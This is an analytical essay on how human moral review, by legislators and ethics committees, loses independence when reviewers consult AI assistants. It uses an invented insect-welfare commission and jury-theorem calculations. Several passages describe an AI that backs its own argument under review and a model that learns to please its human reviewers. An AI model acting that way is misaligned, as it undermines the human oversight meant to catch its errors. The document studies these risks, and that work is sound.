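# Keeping human moral review independent when the reviewers consult AI systems

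## What human moral review is for, and how AI systems have entered it

In moral review, people acting for an institution judge whether to accept a moral argument or a reform based on it. Legislators do this when they debate an animal welfare bill, and research ethics committees do it when they decide whether a clinical trial may go ahead. AI systems can now write fairly long and polished moral arguments, and proposals for using them usually rely on human reviewers to catch the systems' errors. That safeguard becomes doubtful once the reviewers consult AI systems, because their verdicts may then repeat the arguments they had to judge. How often this happens is unknown. Most of the relevant measurements come from scientific peer review, and moral review may well differ.

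In an invented case, an AI system writes a long argument that farmed insects, such as crickets and mealworms, should have legal protection from painful slaughter. It cites behavioural evidence that insects may feel pain, adds that farms kill them in enormous numbers, and concludes that even a modest chance of pain obliges legislators to require quick methods of killing. A government asks a nine-member commission for advice on this text, the argument under review. No member has studied insect nervous systems, and several ask an AI assistant what to make of the argument. The assistant may be the system that wrote it (the author model) or a closely related model. It produces a clear summary, two objections and a reply to each, and these members come to the meeting well prepared and largely in agreement. If the step from behaviour to pain is weaker than it looks, the assistant may miss the weakness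 for the same reason that the author model did, and the members who relied on the assistant will miss it too.

### Why people review moral arguments

Engineers can check their advice on a bridge against load tests, but no comparable test exists for moral advice. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates the difficulty with MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on clinical dilemmas. The program needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and sometimes whole ethical frameworks. Newer systems face the same problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests mainly check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.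 Human judgement is thus the standard for evaluating these models, and it becomes much less useful as a standard if people have taken their judgements from an AI system.

An argument can also persuade without being right. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes reading pseudohistory, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and finding each obviously correct. He adopted a policy, which he calls epistemic learned helplessness, that being unable to refute an argument in a field he does not know is not enough reason to act on it. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true, so Alexander relies on archaeology professors instead.

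The policy leaves the decision to someone whose judgement the listener has independent reason to trust, which for the insect proposal is the commission. The commission cannot apply the same policy and dismiss the argument as strange, since Alexander himself concedes that only people without this defence can discover that something basic is wrong. Someone has to examine the case on its merits, and the public defers to the commission because its members have done so.

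Human review also matters because people can be held accountable for the result. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer whom McQue interviewed for *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, points out that nobody can hold an AI system to account for the words in a statute. A commission that recommends criminal penalties for insect farmers can be asked to explain its reasons, but its members can do so only if the reasons are their own.

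### Legislators

By the summer of 2026, members of the US Congress and their staff were using chatbots for much of their daily work. The New Republic, in *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, cited Washington Post reporting that they used them for speeches, press releases, replies to constituents, questions for hearings and draft amendments. The House had bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot the year before, and it has rules on AI that most of the staffers who spoke to the Post did not know. Some members used chatbots to look up facts. Representative Mike Flood asked where private equity firms were buying single-family homes, and Senator Elizabeth Warren looked up demographic figures. Senator Tommy Tuberville uses ChatGPT more like an adviser. He asks it about Medicare and Medicaid while driving across Alabama, and compared it to talking to an expert who may not be entirely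 correct but will "put you on the right path".

State legislators have less staff and, in some sessions, less time. KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reported that lawmakers had used chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or a vote, or to get background on an unfamiliar issue. The state House had voted on 113 bills in two days that February. Representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, who insists on reading the testimony herself, thought many colleagues were turning to the tools because "they have no other choice". Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House, told McQue that she asks language models to review provisions of her draft bills and suggest revisions, and to condense long bills into a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. Those colleagues may form a view of a bill from an AI-written summary without using a chatbot themselves.

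Companies have begun to sell to this market. McQue describes Vulcan Technologies, founded in 2025, whose platform analyses statutes and generates proposed legal text, and FiscalNote, whose PolicyNote tracks bills, forecasts their outcomes and helps with drafting. In July 2025, Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use Vulcan's technology as part of a drive to cut regulation by a third. FiscalNote claims to have clients in all three branches of the federal government, though it has not disclosed which bodies use PolicyNote.

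*AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Politico investigation, reports that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers check federal bills, now spends longer repairing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch. That judgement comes from one unnamed adviser to the office. The workload figures are firmer, since they come from the office's own testimony. It prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress and had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current one, with average experience down 22 percent since the 116th. These attorneys check legal wording, however, and the members who vote on a bill are responsible for its moral review.

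None of these reports describes a legislator asking a chatbot whether a moral argument is sound, but asking for a summary can come close. A member who asks for a summary of an insect-slaughter bill on the morning of the vote will probably also get the case for the bill and, with fifty other votes that day, may read nothing else about it.

### Research ethics committees

In most countries, the closest thing to routine moral review is the research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Researchers who want to experiment on people must first convince the committee that the risks are acceptable and that participants will give proper consent.

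AI use by these committees is less well documented than AI use by legislatures, and the sources disagree about it. In Kusterbeck's *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (2025), Joel Seah, a doctoral researcher in biomedical ethics in Singapore, said in November 2025 that IRBs were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews and predicted that commercial boards would be the first to do so. Two months earlier one such board, Univo IRB (2025), had announced a platform whose AI flags complex or ambiguous issues and supports board members "in their ethical decision-making". Either Seah's statement was already too broad or the platform uses a different kind of AI from the one he meant. Univo's claim that early adopters cut turnaround times by up to 60 percent comes from its own press release. By March 2026, in *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific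 Guidance in Research Oversight*, another commercial provider, Advarra, was describing AI as a routine part of how people prepare and review research proposals, but its examples were drafting and administrative support.

A clearer case comes from Britain's medicines regulator, which works alongside the ethics committees but is separate from them. Healthcare Management's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* describes AI tools that scan thousands of pages and flag possible problems for the regulator's assessors. The Health Research Authority, which has a role in the ethical side of trial approval, says in *AI and the HRA* only that it needs to consider how it might use AI in its own reviews.

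Other studies have tested particular models. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, examined whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could accurately and consistently extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese research protocols and consent forms. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* (2025) tried the older ChatGPT-3.5 as a prompt for committee discussion. Its answers included sensible points about consent from people with dementia and the side effects of off-label drugs, but little of use on broader ethical issues. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the results are a poor guide to what a current assistant can do.

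Applicants to ethics committees also appear to be using AI. Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, told Kusterbeck that his board had begun to receive protocols that members thought were partly AI-written, because they departed from the expected format. The board now asks applicants whether they used AI. AI may therefore have shaped the arguments for a study's acceptability before any committee member consults an assistant.

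### The case for assistance

Kolstoe, a bioethicist at the University of Portsmouth who chairs a research ethics committee, begins with how much these committees have to read. Protocols for clinical trials often run to hundreds of pages and sometimes to thousands, and researchers complain that committees are slow and reach inconsistent decisions. An AI system could read the documents quickly, draw on earlier protocols and decisions, and propose remedies for the ethical problems it found. Kolstoe separates this work from the final opinion on whether a study should proceed, which he thinks must stay a human decision. That separation is hard to maintain, because a committee can take the final vote itself after the system has done most of the analysis by identifying the issues and suggesting the remedies.

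The fullest proposal comes from Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*. They want language models adapted to a particular board in two ways: by further training on research ethics literature and the board's own past decisions, and by a retrieval system that lets the model look up current rules and precedents as it writes. Such a model could

- screen incoming applications for missing information and obvious concerns;
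- write a preliminary report with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits;
- compare a proposed decision with the board's precedents and flag departures;
- answer members' questions during deliberation.

Difficult calls and final decisions would stay with people, and the proposal asks for pilot studies before anyone relies on it.

The use of AI in ethics review responds to real problems. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite underfunded and overworked offices, boards that treat similar studies differently, and the lack of any searchable record of past decisions. Seah told Kusterbeck that some American IRB offices consist of one person. Delays vary by country, though. British committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*. Applications rose by 3.1 percent that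 year, but the Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) puts the review time for commercially sponsored studies at 29 days, less than half the target of 60. Even where reviews are fast, inconsistent decisions and the lack of searchable records would still be arguments for using AI.

A reviewer might also consult an assistant because its moral advice seems good. In a study first released as a preprint and published in final form in 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues had 900 people rate advice from GPT-4o against advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Scientific American reported from the preprint that the raters found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The raters had no answer key to show which advice was correct, and they may have responded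 to the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of an earlier study with a similar design. High ratings also carry a risk for a commission, because members are least likely to question advice they regard highly. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol (2025) calls ChatGPT "a credible ethics adviser" for doctors and recommends a human second opinion on important matters, which assumes that the second person has not also asked ChatGPT.

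### The worry in print

Some of the clearest warnings about deference to AI come from people who favour the technology. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that board members could become "overly deferential" to a model's reasoning and recommendations, especially when these look logical and authoritative, and gradually lose their independent judgement. In SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB?*, an interview about the proposal, Seah says that reviewers may come to see the system as an expert and accept its suggestions at face value. He told Kusterbeck that ethics committees might be more exposed than hospitals because a doctor is trained to question an AI diagnosis, whereas IRB members are typically clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders or lay people, and many boards have no ethicist to question an AI system's ethics. In the SPIRIT interview, he also concludes from this that some deference might be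 warranted if a system proved accurate and a board lacked expertise.

*When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, a paper on research ethics oversight, argues that adding a human reviewer can make matters worse. Reviewers may over-rely on the model, and a model that learns from their feedback may learn to please them. Two legal scholars made related points about legislation to McQue. Cary Coglianese said the speed and polish of AI output may tempt policymakers to treat it as reliable guidance, and Ryan Calo said models trained on existing laws may pull new ones towards past practice. In the insect case that pull would work against the reform, so an assistant shared by several reviewers could bias their verdicts in the same direction even if it didn't favour the argument under review. The forum post *AI's latest casualty* (2026) argues that language models let scientific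 peer reviewers outsource judgement without accountability.

These warnings concern people who defer to a machine. They don't address the possibility that a related model also wrote the material under review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that problem most directly, in the context of software engineering. It concludes that when models certify other models in a closed loop, verification loses the independence that makes it informative. A commission adds people to the loop, which helps only to the extent that they exercise their own judgement.

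Such a loop could easily form in ethics review under the Chat-IRB proposal. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the same screening function as the board to improve their applications before submission, so one model could help shape a protocol and then help the board assess it. They also propose regular audits that compare the model's recommendations with the board's final decisions and use the differences to retrain it. If board members defer to the model, those differences shrink and become less informative, and an auditor could easily mistake the deference for the model's accuracy.

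## What it means for reviewers to be independent

All nine members of the insect commission could truthfully say that they had reached their verdicts independently, even if every verdict came from the same chatbot. They would mean that no colleague had told them how to vote. The government that asked for their advice would probably understand more by the word. It would expect that nine people had worked through the argument, that they were unlikely to have all made the same mistake, and that none of them owed anything to its author. Reviewers can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so the conditions need separate names:

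- Separation: the reviewers do not talk to one another or copy one another before giving their verdicts.
- Uncorrelated errors: among cases with the same right answer and the same difficulty, one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely.
- Detachment: the reviewers are free of the party whose argument they judge.
- Own judgement: each reviewer could have reached the opposite verdict on her own reasoning.

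Suppose two members read the insect argument at home, ask the same assistant whether it succeeds, and send the chair the answer they get. Neither knows what the other did, so a chair who checks only that they worked separately will find nothing wrong. But both will probably miss any flaw that the assistant misses, so their errors are now correlated. If the assistant is the author model, they have also taken advice from the model whose argument they are judging. And a member who would have sent in the opposite answer just as readily has not used her own judgement. Members can still avoid these problems, because they can read the assistant's answer and reject it.

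A reviewer is usually called detached when they have no money or loyalty at stake. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI assistant has no fee at stake, but if it is the model that wrote the argument under review, it may miss the same flaws it missed when writing it.

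### Why agreement counts as evidence

The best-known reason for trusting a panel over a single judge is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, states it for an odd number of voters who decide by majority between two options, one of them correct. The voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and each votes without influence from the others or any outside factor. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, notes that 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time produce a correct majority 98 percent of the time.

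The theorem requires members to be independent in whether they are right or wrong, and Estlund warns against confusing this with a lack of agreement. Two competent members will often agree because both tend to find the right answer. The theorem fails when one member's mistake is a sign that the other has made it too.

The votes alone don't show which kind of agreement a panel has reached. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes this point about someone who puts one question to several AI systems. A unanimous panel's votes look the same whether it is right or wrong, and advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent ones. The same is true of nine people who all consulted one assistant. The government has to know how they reached agreement to judge how much weight to give it.

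### Shared causes without contact

Reviewers who are kept apart can still make correlated errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. If the defendant is guilty, a sunny day makes every juror more likely to err, so one juror's mistaken vote to acquit is some evidence that the others will also acquit, even if the jurors have never spoken to each other.

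Contact between reviewers, on the other hand, may do less harm than it seems to. Estlund reports that the political philosophers John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron disagreed about this. Rawls thought that people's votes were clearly not independent, because discussion influences their views. Waldron replied that discussion is harmless unless one person votes a certain way just because another did. If Waldron is right, the members of a commission can debate the insect argument at length and still make uncorrelated errors, as long as they don't simply vote with whoever spoke best.

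Reviewers of the same case always share at least the case itself, so Dietrich and Spiekermann propose a weaker requirement. They define the problem facing a group as the truth of the matter together with every common cause of the members' opinions, such as the evidence and the weather. The members count as independent if their opinions are independent given that problem, and people who do not influence one another will normally meet this condition. But the theorem's conclusion is then weaker. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the proportion of easy problems, meaning those where the evidence and circumstances lead people towards the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that shows a false negative, where it won't help to bring in more doctors to look at the same test.

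An assistant that all nine members consult is a common cause of this kind. On Dietrich and Spiekermann's definition, nine members who all repeated its answer could still count as independent, because the answer would be part of the problem. The harm would instead appear as a larger share of hard problems. This definition is consistent, but it hides the effect of sharing an assistant, which is what a commission most needs to see. The commission can change whether its members share an assistant, but not how difficult the evidence on insects is. The definition of uncorrelated errors above therefore holds only the truth and the difficulty of the case constant, and lets the assistant's answer vary.

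### Following the same leader

A shared assistant resembles the opinion leader that voting theorists have long studied, an outside source that influences voters but does not vote. Estlund argued that voters who follow the same leader can still be independent of one another. Voters who always follow a fallible leader will all be wrong whenever it is. But suppose someone votes with the editorials of the New York Times seven times out of ten. If she chooses when to depart from them no better than at random, her errors will still tend to coincide with those of other readers. If she can recognise the paper's blind spots, or the commercial pressures on it, she may vote better than she would have done alone and remain independent of the other readers.

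Estlund also argues that deference to a leader does not in itself break independence if the leader and voters all do better than chance and each voter is right at least as often as she agrees with the leader. To meet the second condition, a commission member who sides with the assistant on nine arguments out of ten would have to be right about at least nine out of ten, which is demanding for someone with no training in the subject.

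Even this rule is probably too lenient. Estlund supports it with invented figures for two voters who, he says, are independent of each other both when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong. But when the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so independence requires both to be right in 25 percent of those cases, and his figures give 23.75. The gap is small, but no change to the figures could close it without changing the rest of his example. If two people have no link except the leader, and both do better when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong, their errors must correlate. Something else would have to cancel the correlation, and Estlund finds it hard to imagine what could do so in real votes. Full independence therefore requires a member to be as likely to reach the right verdict when the assistant is wrong as when it is right.

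*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) also reaches a less hopeful conclusion than Estlund's: a leader can make voters' beliefs correlate, and the jury theorem can fail when the leader is reliable. This matters for assistants because members have the most reason to follow a reliable one. They would probably make fewer mistakes with its help, but they would share more of those that remained.

### When a second opinion adds something

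Goldman asks what a layperson should conclude when several experts agree. A government reading the commission's advice is in the same position. He starts with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers repeat it.

This holds even if the followers aren't slavish. A follower might agree with the guru only 40 percent of the time, and her agreement would still add no evidence if she was just as likely to agree when he was wrong as when he was right. Goldman calls her a non-discriminating reflector. If the commission's members are non-discriminating reflectors of the assistant, their nine votes carry no more weight than the assistant's endorsement. If the assistant also endorses whatever the author model writes, sound or unsound, the votes add no evidence that the argument is sound.

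A follower's agreement adds evidence only if she is less likely to agree with a false claim than with a true one. This is easier to achieve than full independence, and Goldman describes two ways to do it. She can form her belief without relying on the other person, as a second eyewitness does. Or she can listen to his reasons, think of objections he never considered, and accept his conclusion only once she has answered them. A member who reads the studies of insect behaviour herself is using the first method. One who starts from the assistant's analysis and looks for gaps in it is using the second, though whether reviewers carry out such checks well is a separate question.

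Philosophers dispute the principle behind Goldman's argument, the common view that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. *When experts disagree* (2006) claims that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey also rejects it in a 2013 chapter. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her reasoning with a logic exam. A cheating student sees that Beth and Chad have the same answer and Anna a different one, then realises that Chad copied Beth. The two-to-one majority no longer seems to favour Beth's answer. Lackey replies that Chad's agreement adds nothing only if he parroted Beth. If he double-checked her work, or first satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement gives the cheating student a further reason to trust her answer.

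On this view, a commission member who can vouch for her assistant still contributes something. She might have tested it for months on questions whose answers she knew, and watched for signs that it was unreliable on questions about animals. A government that doesn't know how good the assistant is could then learn from her vote that a careful person trusts it. But her vote is mostly evidence about the assistant, and gives little evidence about whether this particular argument is sound.

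Barnett agrees that the way people rely on a source matters, but he gives a case in which the agreement of careful, rational people still adds nothing. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by the way the birds strut. Both methods are right nine times in ten, everyone has good evidence for the method they use, and nobody has copied anybody. The millions say a certain chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker who knows that nobody misapplies either method has no reason to side with the millions, because they were certain to agree with one another. Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing when anyone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. Members who share an assistant resemble the people who watch the strut. Each may have excellent reasons for trusting it, but where they simply accept its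 answer, they are still using only one method.

### Six cases from the commission

The table applies the four conditions to six kinds of member. It assumes that the assistant is the author model and, in the last three rows, that another member has also used it. The entries are based on reasoning about typical cases, not on measurement.

| Case | Separation | Uncorrelated errors | Detachment | Own judgement |
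|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two had the same teacher | kept | weakened | kept | kept |
| Two read the same book | kept | weakened | kept | kept |
| Two asked the assistant for a verdict and accepted it | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| One asked it only for a summary | kept | weakened | weakened | partly kept |
| One asked it for the best objections | kept | weakened | weakened | kept |
| One used no AI but read a colleague's AI-assisted briefing | lost | weakened | weakened | partly kept |

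An obvious objection is that people have always shared sources such as teachers and books, and nobody disbands a committee because its members went to the same university. Two members who had the same philosophy teacher may both be too ready to treat avoidance of injury as a sign of pain, and they will both err where that habit misleads them. But the teacher never assessed the insect argument, so each member has to apply the training to it herself, and former pupils of the same teacher often disagree.

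A book is a closer comparison to an AI assistant. If a popular book on insect minds exaggerates one experiment, every member who relies on it will probably give that experiment too much weight. The damage is worse if the argument under review cites the same book, because members then can't use it to catch the error. But anyone can read the book, and a critic can point to the page. An assistant addresses the exact argument a member has to judge, and often nobody else sees its answer. An assistant therefore differs greatly from older shared sources, though only in degree.

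The risk to independence is greatest for the two members who ask for a verdict, because the assistant answers the question that the government put to them. Such a member can check her independence by imagining that the assistant had said the opposite. If she would have accepted that answer too, she did not reach the verdict herself.

The member who asks only for a summary has to reach her own verdict, but she reasons from only what the assistant included. Suppose the full argument concedes in one sentence that mealworms might pull away from heat without feeling anything. If the summary omits that sentence, neither she nor anyone else who relied on a similar summary can give it any weight. She is also less detached, because the model that wrote the argument has in effect presented its own case to her. Reading the original would fix most of this.

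Asking for the best objections is the most defensible use of the three. It can bring up points that the member would never have thought of, and she still has to decide whether they succeed. She may well make fewer mistakes than she would alone. But if the assistant misses an objection, she can't get it from the assistant, and a colleague who asked the same assistant will probably lack it too. Goldman's critical route also depends on considering objections that the original source never considered, and the argument may already answer the objections that come from the author model.

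The member who avoids AI but reads a colleague's briefing is the only one to lose separation, because she has taken in a colleague's analysis before giving her verdict. If the colleague wrote the briefing with the assistant, she also picks up the assistant's omissions, even though she can truthfully say she did not use AI. She has less reason to suspect those omissions in a colleague's words than if she had seen them on a chatbot's screen.

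### The working definition

Of the four conditions, the one requiring uncorrelated errors determines how much the reviewers' agreement shows about an argument. "Independence," used without a qualifier, therefore means that among arguments of equal merit that are equally difficult for reviewers working without an assistant, one reviewer's error does not make another's more likely. Independence is a matter of degree, and few real panels have it fully.

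The definition does not require members to be competent. Nine members who decided by tossing coins would be perfectly independent, and a commission might sensibly accept some correlation between its members' errors if they made fewer of them. The definition also does not require members to be detached or to use their own judgement. If each member adopted the verdict of a different assistant, and those assistants erred on different arguments, the members would be independent but unable to explain their reasons to the insect farmers whose methods they wanted to outlaw.

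A deeper limit is that the definition assumes that verdicts can be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems, and their *Independent Opinions?* excludes views on which people's own opinions make an answer correct. Someone who believes that a society's collective decision determines what it owes to insects will reject that assumption for the final moral question. She can still accept it for much of what the commission has to examine, such as whether the behavioural evidence supports a claim about pain and whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

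## How much a panel's agreement shows when its members share an adviser

If all nine commission members have consulted one assistant, their nine votes tell the government less than nine separate judgements would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, put this in general terms: a set of dependent sources, taken together, is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. For a panel, that smaller number is the effective number of reviewers. A formula from survey statistics gives it:

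effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers, and ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' errors, averaged over all pairs. ρ is 0 if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes together.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of members who judge correctly, which measures how widely chance moves that share. If members err independently, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the variance is one member's variance divided by n. Luck cancels less when errors are correlated, and a correlation of ρ between each pair of members' errors multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by the same factor gives the size of the independent panel whose share would vary as much.

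Nine reviewers count as nine when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. Between those values, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. If ρ is 0.25, nine reviewers count as three, a hundred count as 3.9, and no panel counts as more than four. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models acting as judges and found that they counted as about two.

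### Three versions of the commission

The effective number does not measure how often a panel reaches the right verdict. Estimating that requires a model of how members vote, and a simple one is enough to show the main effects. Suppose that each of the nine members, judging alone, judges correctly 70 percent of the time, whether the proposal is right or wrong, and that five votes decide. These figures and those for the assistant below are invented, and nobody has measured them for moral review.

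In case A, all nine members judge alone. The majority is then right 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single member. A unanimous vote is much stronger evidence than a majority alone. A member votes yes with probability 0.7 if the proposal is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so each yes vote multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by 7/3, and nine multiply them by about 2,050. A government that had thought the proposal equally likely to be right or wrong could now be almost certain that it is right.

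In case B the members share an assistant that is also right 70 percent of the time. Each member adopts the assistant's view with probability 0.5 and otherwise judges for herself. Karge analyses this opinion-leader model and shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, ρ is the square of the probability of following, because two members' votes come from the same source only when both have followed the leader. Here that happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time, so ρ is 0.25 and the nine members count as three.

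Each member is still right 70 percent of the time, but the members now tend to be right or wrong together. When the assistant is right, each member is right with probability 0.85 and the majority is almost always right. When the assistant is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.35 and the majority is right only 17 percent of the time. Since the assistant is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time overall. A unanimous yes is worth about 26 to 1, because one mistake by the assistant can now produce a unanimous error that would otherwise take nine separate mistakes.

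With three fully independent reviewers, the majority would be right slightly more often (78 percent), and a unanimous verdict would be slightly less reliable (odds of about 13 to 1). The effective number is therefore a good guide to the size of the loss, but exact figures require working out the particular case.

Enlarging the commission would not help in case B. Its majority is most accurate with five to seven members, still at about 75 percent. As the panel grows further, its accuracy gradually falls to 70 percent, because a large panel is right exactly when the assistant is. Karge credits Goodin and Spiekermann with finding the threshold for this effect. Members who are right 70 percent of the time cross it when they follow the assistant more than two times in seven. The error correlation at that threshold is only about 0.08, which an institution could easily dismiss.

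In case C, the assistant is the author model, and it always backs its own argument. Members still follow it half the time. Each member votes yes with probability 0.85 if the proposal is right and 0.65 if it is wrong.

| | A: all judge alone | B: shared assistant, right 70% of the time | C: assistant is the author model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right proposal passes | 90% | 75% | 99% |
| A wrong proposal passes | 10% | 25% | 83% |
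| Odds from a unanimous yes | 2,050 to 1 | 26 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The commission in case C barely works as a check. A member who takes the author model's view votes yes whatever the merits of the insect argument, and on average four or five of the nine members do this. To stop a wrong proposal, at least five members must judge for themselves and judge correctly. Each does both with probability 0.35, so five or more do so only 17 percent of the time. If half of all proposals were right, the commission would reach the right verdict 58 percent of the time, less often than a single member who had never used the assistant.

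The effective-number formula does not detect this failure. The author model gives the same answer on every wrong proposal, so it does not lead members to err together on some wrong proposals and not others. On those proposals alone, ρ is 0 and the formula counts nine independent reviewers. The correlation appears only if someone pools right and wrong proposals. With equal numbers of each, it is about 0.26, close to the figure for case B. A low error correlation is therefore reassuring only if the members were also not influenced by the model that wrote the argument.

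Dissent, however, keeps its full value as evidence in case C, because only a member who judged for herself can vote no. Each no counts against the proposal by 7 to 3, while each yes counts for it by only 17 to 13. A six-to-three vote therefore passes the proposal even though it is evidence against it, by about 2.5 to 1, and a seven-to-two vote is close to neutral. Requiring seven yes votes would cut the share of wrong proposals that pass from 83 percent to 34 percent and still let through 86 percent of the right ones. But the government could set that threshold sensibly only if it knew how often members had followed the author model.

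### When the assistant helps

Case B assumes that the assistant is no better than the members, but people consult an adviser because it knows more than they do. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time and everything else stays the same, the majority is right 91 percent of the time, slightly more often than the majority of nine members judging alone. If the assistant is right less than about 89 percent of the time, the commission loses more from shared mistakes than it gains from better advice, even though each member has individually become more accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a basic tension here between voters' competence and their independence.

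With the 90 percent assistant, the government would get slightly better advice, but unanimity would be much weaker evidence that a given piece of advice is sound. A unanimous yes would support the verdict by about 100 to 1, compared with 2,050 to 1 when members work alone.

A good assistant helps most where the members know least. Suppose each member alone is right 55 percent of the time. A panel of nine then reaches the right verdict 62 percent of the time. If each member follows the assistant on half of their votes, and the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, the panel's accuracy rises to 79 percent. This may well describe the insect commission on questions about nervous systems, which none of its members has studied. But the assistant alone would have been right 80 percent of the time, so on those questions the commission adds nothing to its adviser's accuracy.

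None of this helps the commission in case C, because an assistant that always backs its own argument is only as accurate as the arguments it writes. If 89 percent of those arguments were right, the commission's overall record would match that of members working alone. It would look reliable from the outside but would still pass 83 percent of the wrong arguments. A record of good verdicts is therefore poor evidence that a commission can catch bad arguments if it has seen few of them.

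An author model may not always defend its own argument, particularly if members ask it for criticism. Suppose that, when asked, it opposes half of its wrong proposals and none of its right ones. Wrong proposals then pass 42 percent of the time, and a unanimous yes favors the proposal being right by about 22 to 1. This is much better than case C, but the commission still passes four times as many wrong proposals as it would without the assistant. It also matters that the assistant opposes wrong proposals more often than right ones. If it attacks any proposal on request, and members adopt the attack as their verdict half the time, the fixed yes becomes a fixed no and a right proposal fails 83 percent of the time.

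Members can also consider the adviser's objections and then reach their own verdicts. If this raised each member's accuracy from 70 to 75 percent and left their errors uncorrelated, the majority would be right 95 percent of the time. It is hard to keep errors uncorrelated when everyone has read the same list of objections, but the figure shows how much a commission could gain from help that leaves the judging to its members.

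The number of members who consult the assistant also matters. If only two of the nine consult the ordinary assistant from case B, the majority is right 89 percent of the time, almost as often as when all members judge alone. If those two instead consult the author model and follow it half the time, wrong proposals pass 21 percent of the time, twice the rate for members judging alone. If they always follow it, wrong proposals pass 35 percent of the time, because five of the remaining seven members must then vote no to block one. Two members can affect the result this much because a majority of nine is often narrow.

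In this model, a shared assistant improves the panel's verdict if it is far more accurate than the members, if the members would do little better than chance without it, or if it improves their own judgement without replacing it. An assistant that is only as accurate as the members makes the verdict worse.

### Why people over-read agreement

All of this would matter less if governments discounted agreement that came from a common source, but experiments suggest that many people do not. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with that of a different computer.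 Both groups had the same information, since the second group could use A's estimate to work out the other three.

In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The group with the shared source saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those numbers counts computer A several times and gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the group with separate estimates and 9.1 in the group with the shared source. Answers differed in the predicted direction in nine rounds out of ten, and the mistake cost participants almost half of what they could expect to earn from accuracy. Enke and Zimmermann call this mistake correlation neglect. On their scale, where 0 means fully correcting for the shared source and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 for the group with the shared source and 0.05 for the other. Most people were close to 0 or 1, and those with better school grades and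 test scores tended to do better.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the error. Tripling the payment made participants spend longer on the task but did not change the error. People could do the arithmetic once they had noticed the problem. The error essentially disappeared when the task was simplified to two computers and one intermediary, and it returned when the researchers added more messages without making the arithmetic harder. It also shrank substantially when participants alternated between shared and separate sources, which drew their attention to the difference.

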